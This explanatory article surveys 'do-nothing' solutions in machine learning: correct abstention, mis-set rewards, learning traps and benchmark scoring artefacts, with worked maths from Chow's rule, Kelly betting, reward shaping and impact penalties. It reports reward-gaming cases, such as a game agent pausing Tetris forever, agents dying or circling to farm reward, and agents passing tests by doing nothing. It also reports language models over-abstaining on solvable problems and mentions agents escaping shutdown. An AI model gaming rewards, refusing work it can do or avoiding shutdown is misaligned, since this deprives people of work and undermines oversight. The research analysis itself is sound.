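# Do-nothing solutions in machine learning: when and why trained systems learn not to act

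## What counts as a do-nothing solution

A do-nothing solution is a behaviour, usually learned by a machine, in which the system always takes the inactive option. For example, a robot stands still, a bidder never wins an auction, or a chatbot answers every question with "I don't know". Such solutions occur in many fields where people build systems by scoring behaviour and keeping whatever scores well. Some are failures, but others are the best decision available, and it can be hard to tell which from the system's behaviour alone.

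Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) provides a small example from video games. It describes a pair of programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console of the 1980s. The paper came out on 1 April in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK (2013), a spoof conference at Carnegie Mellon University, but the programs are real and Murphy documents them closely.

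One program, learnfun, reads a short recording of a person playing. It looks for places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the numbers tend to go up during play, such as the score, the level or the character's position, and treats a rise in those numbers as winning. The other, playfun, searches for button presses that push the numbers up. It chooses ten frames of input at a time, about a sixth of a second, by simulating 40 possible continuations.

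Playfun did well on Super Mario Bros. but was awful at Tetris. It stacked the pieces worse than a random player would, perhaps because the game awards a few points for placing any piece, and it cleared no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Playfun also paused in another game, Bubble Bobble, once for about a thousand frames, until its search happened on a promising sequence. It then unpaused and killed three monsters. Murphy guesses that the paused game still scored as modest progress because some memory locations, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, kept counting up. The numbers that learnfun picked out for Tetris seem to have included frame counters too. Playfun never unpaused in Tetris because it had no better move left.

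### Policy, reward and coverage

Murphy's programs ran a new search for good moves at every step. Most systems in this field instead learn a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 90 cm humanoid robot that crosses rough ground. The policy receives the robot's sensor readings and a commanded speed, and outputs target joint positions fifty times a second.

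The reward is the number that training is meant to maximize. This robot earns reward for moving at the commanded speed and for staying upright. It gets a penalty, or negative reward, when anything but its feet hits an obstacle or when a foot lands over a hole. The robot learns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning, without being told where to put its feet. Simulated robots try different actions, and an algorithm adds up the reward that followed and adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely.

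Policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to stop in front of the obstacle, where the robot was in no danger of falling. Chen and colleagues report that the robot never crossed with only the original reward for matching the commanded speed. They added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded one, so that the robot could slow down to step carefully and still earn reward for advancing.

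Standing still is easy to recognise as inaction. The equivalent in an auction is to pass or to bid so low that one always loses, and in a financial market it is to hold cash. A market maker is a trader that offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the difference between the two prices. In *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025), one version of the simulated market maker has eight options at each step, one of which is not to trade.

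A system can also be inactive without having any such option. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) describes a market maker whose reward stayed flat for long periods. According to the paper, the agent had probably set its buying and selling prices at levels that discouraged anyone from trading with it. Adding a penalty for holding too much stock or too little cash produced higher rewards and, in the paper's interpretation, more profitable activity. This is a counterexample to the idea that penalties always push a system towards doing nothing.

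For a language model, inaction usually means declining to answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes this an explicit option by adding a special symbol to the vocabulary from which the model picks its next word. If the model picks that symbol, it stops writing and a fallback takes over, such as a refusal or a referral elsewhere. The fallback earns a fixed reward, which the designer can raise or lower to make the model use it more or less often.

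A system abstains when it chooses the inactive option in one case, whatever form that option takes. A do-nothing policy abstains in every case. Researchers use coverage, the share of cases in which a system acts or answers, to measure where it falls between never acting and always acting. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tracks coverage on one hard logic puzzle, which asks which of five people always lie. A model trained without a penalty for wrong answers never abstained, and was right in 40.6% of its attempts and wrong in 48.4%. After training with a penalty, the model abstained in 70.3% of attempts (29.7% coverage), and wrong answers fell to 7.8%. With an even higher penalty, coverage fell to zero.

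Zero coverage is not alarming on a puzzle that the model gets right two times in five. On an easy puzzle it would be.

### Four cases

Take a task at which a system succeeds with probability 0.7. A success pays 1, abstaining pays 0, and a failure costs λ (the Greek letter lambda), which is the penalty weight. On average, acting is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times \lambda .$$

With λ = 4 this comes to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Each attempt loses half a point on average while abstaining loses nothing, so abstaining scores best, and training that works properly will produce a policy that never attempts the task. (The general rule, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives it, is to act only when the chance of success exceeds λ/(1+λ), which here is 0.8.)

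Whether that policy is good depends on how much harm a failure really does, which is determined outside the training process. If the harm really is 4, the system is right to stay out. This is **correct abstention**, meaning inaction that is best both under the reward and for the designer's purpose.

Now suppose that a failure really does only 1 unit of harm, and that the designer set the penalty at 4 out of caution or copied it from an older project. An attempt would be worth 0.4 to the designer, and the system forgoes that value every time it does nothing. This is a **mis-set reward**, under which inaction scores best although the designer wants action. The training still worked, because it found the best policy for the reward it was given. Murphy's paused Tetris game fits best here, although nobody set its reward by hand; learnfun inferred the reward from a recording and included some counters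 along with the score.

Suppose next that λ is also 1 in training. Acting is now worth 0.4 under the training reward, so an agent that still abstains is in a **learning trap**, meaning that an active policy would score higher but training does not find it or return to it.

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) documents a learning trap in a simulated auction where the winner pays its own bid. Bids above 5 win. The learner began with bids of around 10, so it won from the start and could raise its reward by bidding less. With one common training method, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there until training ended. The most profitable bids lie just above 5, so as the learner improves, its bids approach the point where it starts to lose. One adjustment that is slightly too large can put nearly all its bids below the threshold,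 and from then on it wins no auctions and earns nothing.

It is hard for a system that has stopped winning bids to start again. In the simplest method that Kumar and colleagues tested, the size of each adjustment depends on the reward that followed the action, so if every reward in a batch is zero, the adjustment is zero too. More elaborate methods still make adjustments, but not necessarily towards winning bids.

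Murphy ran into a similar problem while developing playfun. The search gave more weight to button sequences that had seemed to help, and "press no buttons" usually seemed to help a little because of those same internal counters. The weight of that sequence grew until every continuation the search considered was just waiting. The inferred objective was partly responsible, but Murphy fixed the problem in the search, by capping the weights and keeping some of the continuations random.

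A trap can start from a single bad experience, even without numerical training. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a language-model agent tried and failed to fuse two gems in a game, stated "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. *Learn2Play Bench* presents this as an illustration of how exploration can stop and does not estimate how often it happens.

A **scoring artefact** comes from a flaw in the test and can occur even when the training has none. Suppose a test mistakenly awards a point whenever nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing gets 1 point per task, while one that acts and succeeds 70% of the time may get 0.7 or less.

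*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found this fault in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. But the scorer mainly checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state. An agent that quits immediately leaves the database unchanged, which is the right state when the request should be refused. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

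A scorer that is strict about wrong actions can still pass an agent that does nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same scorer, which correctly gave a zero to a transcript with one corrupted database entry but still passed an empty transcript on 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Training an agent on such a test would turn this scoring artefact into a mis-set reward.

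### Why the distinction matters

Scores do not distinguish these cases. In each, the agent's record shows no attempts and no failures, and a flawed test will give the same undeserved points to an agent that was right to abstain and to one that was stuck.

The remedy depends on the kind of do-nothing solution. Correct abstention needs none, although a more capable system that succeeded more than 80% of the time would have reason to act even at λ = 4. A mis-set reward needs a new penalty. In a learning trap, the reward may be fine, but the training has to change. When Kumar and colleagues limited the size of each adjustment, their simplest method kept winning in all three runs at every setting they tried, though some runs of the more elaborate method still collapsed. A scoring artefact needs a new scoring rule. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark of labelling tasks, fills in any missing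 answer with an uninformative one and sets its scale so that a set of such answers earns exactly zero.

The wrong remedy can be worse than leaving a do-nothing policy in place. If the correct penalty for a failure is 4 and someone lowers it to 1 to get the system to act, the system will attempt every task and lose an average of 0.5 on each, measured with the correct penalty. If the penalty is wrong and someone responds with longer or better training, the system will still learn to do nothing, because that policy earns the most reward.

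Real systems do not always fit one case. The robot that halts in front of the stepping stones looks like a learning trap, because it would earn the reward it gives up if it crossed at the commanded speed. Adding a term to the reward fixed the problem, but a successful change to the reward does not prove that the old one favoured standing still.

A single training run can include both problems where abstaining is the better choice and problems where it loses reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a language model on problems with numerical answers, and penalized wrong answers so heavily that answering was better than abstaining only above an accuracy of about 0.90. When the model did answer, its accuracy reached 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, so abstaining was the better choice on the average problem. But both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including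 every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Eight successes do not prove a success rate above 0.90, but the model was probably losing reward by abstaining on many of those problems.

Telling the cases apart therefore takes several kinds of evidence. A proof can establish which policy scores best under a given reward, and a controlled experiment can show whether training reaches that policy and, if not, what prevents it. Simulated markets show whether staying out would have beaten the available ways of taking part. Audits of benchmarks show how many points they mistakenly award for inaction. Records from deployed systems show how often inaction happens and whom it affects, but seldom why it happens.

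## Theory: when abstaining is the right decision

A system that succeeds 70% of the time should abstain if a failure loses four times what a success gains. The rule behind this example comes from pattern recognition, where machines sort images or signals into classes and some cases are too unclear to sort safely. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rule for rejecting such cases, and researchers now call it Chow's rule.

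### Chow's rule

Let $p$ be the chance of success. If a success pays 1, a failure costs λ and abstaining pays 0, an attempt is worth $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average. Acting beats abstaining when this is positive:

$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0 \iff p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It rises quickly at first and then creeps towards 1:

| Penalty weight λ | Break-even probability | Average score of an attempt at p = 0.7 | Average score of an attempt at p = 0.85 |
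|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's version in terms of losses. The machine should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the machine should classify only when $p > 1 - c$. This is the same rule with $c$ = 1/(1+λ), or 0.2 when λ = 4, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a success and a failure scores 1 + λ points less.

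The system only has to determine whether $p$ is above a threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With $c$ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so $p$ = 0.88 and $p$ = 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A model deciding whether to answer needs to weigh the penalty by its probability. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2026) quotes a language model that was 95% confident in an answer and stood to gain 1 point or lose 8. The model concluded that the potential loss outweighed the gain. At that confidence, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

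Chow's rule applies to one case at a time, so a do-nothing policy is best only if no case clears the threshold or the system cannot tell which ones do. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.95, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.45. The average is 0.7, so with λ = 4 a system that cannot tell the two apart should never act. A system that can tell them apart should attempt the easy tasks, on which it will average 0.75 points each. An average loss across all attempts is therefore not enough to justify total inaction.

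### How much to stake

A bettor chooses a side and a stake, which can be zero. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that at fair odds the maximum growth rate of a gambler's capital equals the rate at which the gambler receives information about the outcomes. A gambler with no such information therefore has nothing to gain by betting.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a benchmark in which language models bet on football matches, give the stake that follows for a single bet. Let $p$ be the probability of winning, $r$ the net odds (the profit per unit staked if the bet wins) and $f$ the fraction of wealth that the bettor stakes. A win multiplies wealth by $1 + rf$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$. Because these factors compound from bet to bet, the quantity to maximize is the average logarithm of the factor:

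$$p\log(1+rf) + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $pr/(1+rf) = (1-p)/(1-f)$, and solving for $f$ gives the Kelly stake:

$$f^* = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}.$$

The numerator is the expected profit per unit staked. When it is negative, the best stake is zero.

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.90 on both sides of a match. Decimal odds include the returned stake, so $r$ is 0.90, and a bet breaks even at $p$ = 1/1.90 = 0.526. If a bettor believes each side has a 0.50 chance of winning, $f^*$ is about −0.056 for either side, so the right decision is not to bet. A bettor who believes one side has a 0.55 chance should stake (0.495 − 0.45)/0.90 = 0.05, or 5% of wealth, on that side.

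Chow's rule gives the same break-even point, with λ = 1.11 because a losing bet loses 1 and a winning bet gains 0.90. A bettor who puts one side's chance of winning between 0.474 and 0.526 should bet on neither side. This gap comes from the bookmaker's margin, which is around 5.3% when the odds are 1.90 on both sides. That margin is realistic, since Grady and colleagues put the margin in their football odds at around the same figure.

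### When the estimate may be wrong

The Kelly stake treats the bettor's probability as correct. Grady and colleagues also give the growth rate for a bettor whose probability may be wrong, at odds without a margin:

$$\text{growth} = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

Here $p^*$ stands for the true probabilities of the outcomes, $q$ for the probabilities that the market's odds imply, and $p$ for the bettor's own. $D(a\,\|\,b)$, the sum over outcomes of $a \log(a/b)$, measures how far $b$ is from $a$ and is zero only when they are equal. So the first term is the market's error and the second is the bettor's, and the bettor's money grows only if the market's error is larger.

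Suppose the true chance of one side is 0.55 and the market implies 0.50. A bettor who believes 0.55 gains about 0.5% per bet, and one who believes 0.60 roughly breaks even. One who believes 0.65 loses about 1.6% per bet despite backing the right side each time, and so does worse than someone who never bets. The margin leaves even less room for error, because at odds of 1.90 a bettor with the exactly correct belief gains only about 0.11% per bet.

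This calls for fewer bets than the Kelly stake alone implies. A bettor who searches many matches for the largest disagreements with the market will pick out many of their own mistakes. Grady and colleagues describe two corrections made by Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model. He staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which makes bets smaller, and he combined his model's probabilities with those of the betting public, which removes some bets altogether. If the bettor above gives equal weight to their own 0.55 and the market's 0.50, the result is 0.525, just under the break-even point, so the stake falls from 5% of wealth to nothing.

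Some people would not put a single number on the probability. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied such an investor, who divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. In their theory, the probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

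An asset pays 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, and an investor gives the event and its opposite a weight of 0.4 each. The investor values the asset at 0.4 as a buyer. Selling it short means receiving the price now and owing 1 if the event happens, and the investor values that debt at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. At any price between 0.4 and 0.6, both trades look like losses. Dow and Werlang find a range of prices at which an investor neither buys nor sells short, whereas standard theory predicts exactly one.

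*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* shows that the result also holds under weaker conditions and for assets that can lose money, and *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) derives a no-trade range in a later model. The claim that staying out is correct is more debatable. If 0.5 is a good estimate of the event's chance, an investor who declines to buy at 0.45 gives up an expected profit of 0.05. The no-trade range justifies inaction only for someone who accepts that uncertainty about a probability is undesirable in itself.

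*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns from past data whether to treat each patient, and may leave the decision to someone else. Deferring earns the average of the expected outcomes with and without treatment, plus a fixed bonus $b$. Picking the better option beats that average by half the difference between the two outcomes, so deferring is best when the difference is below $2b$. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and the bonus is 0.02, the system should defer whenever treatment changes the expected outcome by less than 0.04.

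The system cannot observe that difference for any patient, because each patient either received the treatment or did not. It therefore uses half the data to find the policy that seems best and others that perform nearly as well. It then modifies each of these policies to defer on patients where the policy disagrees with the one that seemed best, and uses the other half of the data to choose the modified policy with the highest value, including the bonus.

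Sawarni and colleagues prove that its shortfall against the best policy that never defers shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients in the data. But this result treats the bonus as a real gain. If deferring is worth no more than a coin toss between the two options, the bound on the shortfall shrinks more slowly, at roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves it.

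### Excluding the trivial abstainer

If a system is scored only on avoiding errors, it can get a perfect score by never answering. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, deal with this by reporting both coverage, the share of cases the classifier accepts, and the average loss on those cases. A classifier that rejects every case makes no errors but has zero coverage.

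*Knowing When to Quit* presents a way for a language model to stop partway through an answer, and its results show why both accuracy and the share of problems answered matter. A small model, Phi-3, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems when it answered all of them. When the stopping rule was set to abstain on 90% of the problems, the model solved 64% of the rest. It then gave about 6 correct answers per 100 problems instead of 16, which is an improvement only if wrong answers are harmful enough.

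El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask how much a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. They assume some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. The best strategy is to answer only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree on the case. Suppose the classes are "low" and "high", the true rule is a cutoff on a scale, and the examples include a low case at 3 and a high case at 5. The cutoff must lie between 3 and 5, so the classifier can safely answer below 3 and above 5 but has to abstain in between. More examples within that range would narrow it.

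If the set of possible rules is finite, coverage approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. Infinite sets carry no such guarantee in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case, using classifiers that separate two classes by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, in which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to reject every input. The requirement of zero errors leads to the do-nothing policy here, much as the break-even probability approaches 1 when λ grows without limit.

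Designers can also fix the highest acceptable error and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize error. This helps when it is hard to weigh a rejection against an error, for instance because their consequences are measured in different units. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches, like Chow's, lead to a rule that accepts cases whose expected loss is below some threshold, rejects those above it and, if necessary, randomizes among those exactly at it. A minimum coverage rules out the do-nothing policy, but it also forces the system to act when no case is worth attempting.

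Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, instead set a fixed bound on the total number of abstentions. Their learner receives a series of questions and must answer each one accurately or say "I don't know". A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a limit set in advance. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it observes the outcome, though sometimes with noise.

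One example is a bar with $n$ regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two are. If it memorized the outcome for every possible group, it might have to say "I don't know" $2^n$ times, or 1,024 times for ten regulars. If it keeps a list of the possible pairs instead, the outcome it sees after each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so $n(n-1)$ such replies are enough, or 90 for ten regulars. A learner that always says "I don't know" would exceed this bound and fail.

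### What the rules leave out

Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An estimation error changes a decision only if it moves a case across the threshold, so the damage depends on how many cases lie near it.

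Such errors do not always justify more caution. With λ = 4, a system that succeeds 85% of the time but estimates its chance at 75% will abstain, giving up an average of 0.25 points per case.

Good estimates also take a lot of data. Li and colleagues show that $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ tosses are enough to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within $\varepsilon$, with at most a $\delta$ probability of error. By this formula, distinguishing 0.55 from the break-even point of 0.526 with 95% confidence takes around 3,300 tosses, so a bettor would need that many comparable matches.

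The rules also take the price of a failure as given, so following them under a mis-set reward leads to the wrong decision.

Chow's rule and the Kelly stake also ignore what the system could learn by acting. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and wrongly estimates that the others cost 14. It then takes the middle route forever, so it never finds out that the top one costs 12. Continuing can also bring new information within a single answer. *Knowing When to Quit* notes that an answer that looks unpromising halfway may recover, so a rule that waits before deciding can sometimes beat one that stops at the first bad sign.

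The standard model of this problem is the one-armed bandit, in which a learner can either play a slot machine with unknown odds or leave it alone. Suppose that the learner earns 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for a loss, and may play up to 100 times. Half of all machines are good and win 60% of the time, and the rest never win. The first play has a 0.3 chance of winning, below the break-even probability of 0.5, so a learner that applied Chow's rule to each play separately would never start. But after one win, the learner knows that the machine is good and that every later play will earn 0.2 points on average. The best plan is to stop for good if the first three plays all lose, and otherwise to use all 100 plays. This earns about 7.9 points on average, compared with 0 for never playing.

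A good machine loses its first three plays 6.4% of the time. The learner then abandons a machine that would have paid, and never finds out, because not playing produces no evidence. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, similarly showed that a seller choosing among a finite number of prices may never fully learn the demand, even when following the best possible policy.

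Giving up on a good machine fits the definition of a learning trap. Yet no other plan would have earned more on average, given what the learner knew at the start. Trying the machine for longer would be better only if the losses mattered less, for example in a simulator, where they do no real harm.

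## Theory: how a badly set penalty makes inaction optimal

Chow's rule takes the penalty for a failure as given. In most training the designer has to choose that penalty, and a small example shows how much the choice can matter.

A robot can reach a goal worth 10 in 20 steps. Each step costs 0.1. At the end there is a 5% chance of a crash, which costs $P$ and forfeits the goal. On average, trying is worth

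$$0.95 \times 10 - 20 \times 0.1 - 0.05P = 7.5 - 0.05P.$$

If standing still carries no penalty, it scores better than trying whenever $P$ exceeds 150. Chow's rule gives the same threshold. With step penalties included, the robot gains 8 from a success and, at $P$ = 150, loses 152 from a crash, which is 19 times as much. With λ = 19, the break-even probability is 0.95, which is the robot's chance of success.

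Suppose a crash does 20 units of harm, but the designer sets $P$ at 200 to be careful. Trying is worth 6.5 when measured by the real harm but −2.5 under the training reward, so the best policy under that reward is never to move.

### Idling, quitting and surviving

One remedy is to penalize idling too. Suppose an episode (one attempt at the task) lasts up to 100 steps and each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, whether or not the robot moves. Standing still throughout now scores −10, and trying is better unless $P$ exceeds 350.

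Most training discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay, and this weakens the charge for idling. With γ = 0.99, the 100 idle steps subtract about 6.3 from the total reward instead of 10, and the limit on $P$ falls to around 300.

It also works only if the robot can't end the episode. If it can, quitting at once beats idling for 100 steps, and without discounting the limit drops back to 150. Similarly, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, mention a video game agent that learned to die before entering a level where points were harder to score at first.

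Designers sometimes do the reverse and reward the agent for every step it survives. If the example includes a bonus of 0.3 per step, each step brings a net 0.2, and standing still for 100 steps earns 20. Trying to reach the goal earns 4 from its 20 steps and 9.5 from the goal, or 13.5 in all, even with no crash penalty. Trying earns less because reaching the goal ends the episode, and the robot misses 80 steps of bonus. In this example, any survival bonus above about 0.22 per step makes standing still the best policy, however light the crash penalty.

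Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a version with a bicycle that earns a reward for reaching a distant goal and a bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles, staying balanced without making progress.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The survival bonus is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards good behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives another example, in which the shaping goes wrong. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle received a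 bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

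$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), this is the rise in potential. In Klassen's example, a step forward would still earn the extra 3, but a step back would lose 3, so going forward and back would give a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total bonus is the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero however the episode ends, every policy from the same start receives the same total bonus, and the bonus cannot change which policy is best. The same conclusion holds with discounting. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

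Suppose the robot's potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 with each step towards the goal. The first 19 steps earn 5.7 in bonuses, and the last step, which ends the episode, loses 5.7, so trying is still worth 7.5 − 0.05$P$. The survival bonus would be harmless too if a robot whose episode ended early, for whatever reason, received the rest of its 30 points at once, because every policy would then collect 30.

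Shaping of this kind can therefore help with a learning trap but not with a mis-set reward. If $P$ is 200 and standing still carries no penalty, the shaped robot should still never move. If $P$ is 100, trying is worth 2.5, and shaping may help a robot that has not yet discovered this. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that its usefulness depends on those initial estimates and on the task's own rewards, so preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning.

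Robot learning often lacks this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler, direct bonuses, which can change the best policy. The forward-speed bonus that got Chen and colleagues' humanoid across its stepping stones is one of these, so its success doesn't show whether the old reward favoured standing still. If a potential-based bonus had produced the same crossing, the crossing policy would have had to score better than standing still under the old reward too.

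### What published driving rewards tolerate

The penalties so far were invented, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined real ones in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulators, and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

The total reward for three trips could be estimated for nine of the ten reward functions. In the first trip, the car drives well until it crashes halfway; in the second, it stays parked; in the third, it reaches its destination. Nearly everyone would rank the crash lowest and the successful trip highest, but only two of the nine reward functions did. The other seven gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

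| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a town, with a reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a town, with a reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Driving with a planner, with a penalty for missing a target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

These figures depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and one of the seven rewards came from a racing game, where a crash harms nobody. But most of the gaps are too wide for the assumptions to matter. In the first row, the car earns a point per metre, so it gains 500 points for half a kilometre of good driving and loses about 2 for the crash. In the third row, the penalty for missing the target speed is so large that parking scores much worse than crashing, which is the danger of using a heavy penalty for idling to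 prevent inaction.

The second row includes an accidental reward for standing still. With a target speed of 30 km/h, a parked car received 0.25 per step, while a car at the right speed received 1. At ten steps a second, eight minutes of parking would have produced as much reward as a successful one-kilometre trip. To prevent this, training episodes ended if the car stopped without an obstacle or a red light in front of it.

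For a reward that ranks the three trips correctly, Knox and colleagues also calculate how many crashes it tolerates. Let $G$ stand for the total reward of a trip. Driving and staying parked score equally when the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

For the intersection, the required success rate is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. It would be 0.93 if waiting were free. The reward as written therefore favours driving over parking for any car that completes more than about five crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is a collision every 0.11 km. Under the stricter of the two correct rewards, the threshold was a collision every 1.02 km, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

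These errors encourage the opposite of a do-nothing policy, but designers may have made them partly for fear of producing one. By the same formula, for the first reward in the table to make driving worthwhile only at 1,000 km or more per collision, the crash penalty would have to be about a million points, while a successful trip earns 1,003. An agent early in training that crashed on one trip in ten would lose around 100,000 points a trip on average, and would score far better by staying parked.

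Knox and colleagues discuss this objection. A severe penalty may correctly reflect the danger of a crash and still leave the learner stuck, because at its current skill level it should not drive. The robot in the first example has the same problem at $P$ = 100. Trying is worth −47 while it crashes half the time, and 2.5 once it crashes only 5% of the time.

They propose keeping the true penalty and changing the training. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A permanently light penalty also gets the car moving, but the final policy is optimal for a world where crashes hardly matter.

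It is not clear how many of the nine rewards came about this way. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. If a group stops adjusting when the car starts to drive, its process includes no check of what the reward implies about crashes.

### Charging for changes to the world

A crash penalty covers one harm that the designer thought of. An impact penalty is meant to cover harms the designer didn't think of, by penalizing any change the agent makes to the world. With such a penalty, a robot carrying a box across a room should go around a vase in its path even though nobody mentioned vases.

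Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into parts. The designer picks a baseline, which is a state of the world to compare with the present one, and a measure $d$ of how far the present state $s$ deviates from the baseline $s'$. At each step the agent then receives its task reward minus a weighted deviation:

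$$r - \beta\, d(s; s').$$

A simple deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so once the robot has broken one vase it can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability instead looks at every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

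Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, from 0 for impossible to 1. For example, a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, and we ignore how long it takes to get from one state to another. At the start the agent can reach all four combinations. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two combinations in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one combination, and the deviation is 0.75.

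Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced, uses a list of other goals in place of a list of states. For each goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty, before weighting, is

$$\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

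Suppose there are two such goals. If the agent does nothing, it could collect 6 on the first and 4 on the second. After some action, it could collect 3 and 5. The changes add up to 4, and dividing by the do-nothing total of 10 gives a penalty of 0.4. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and the designer wants to discourage that. The goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their small test worlds.

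### The choice of baseline

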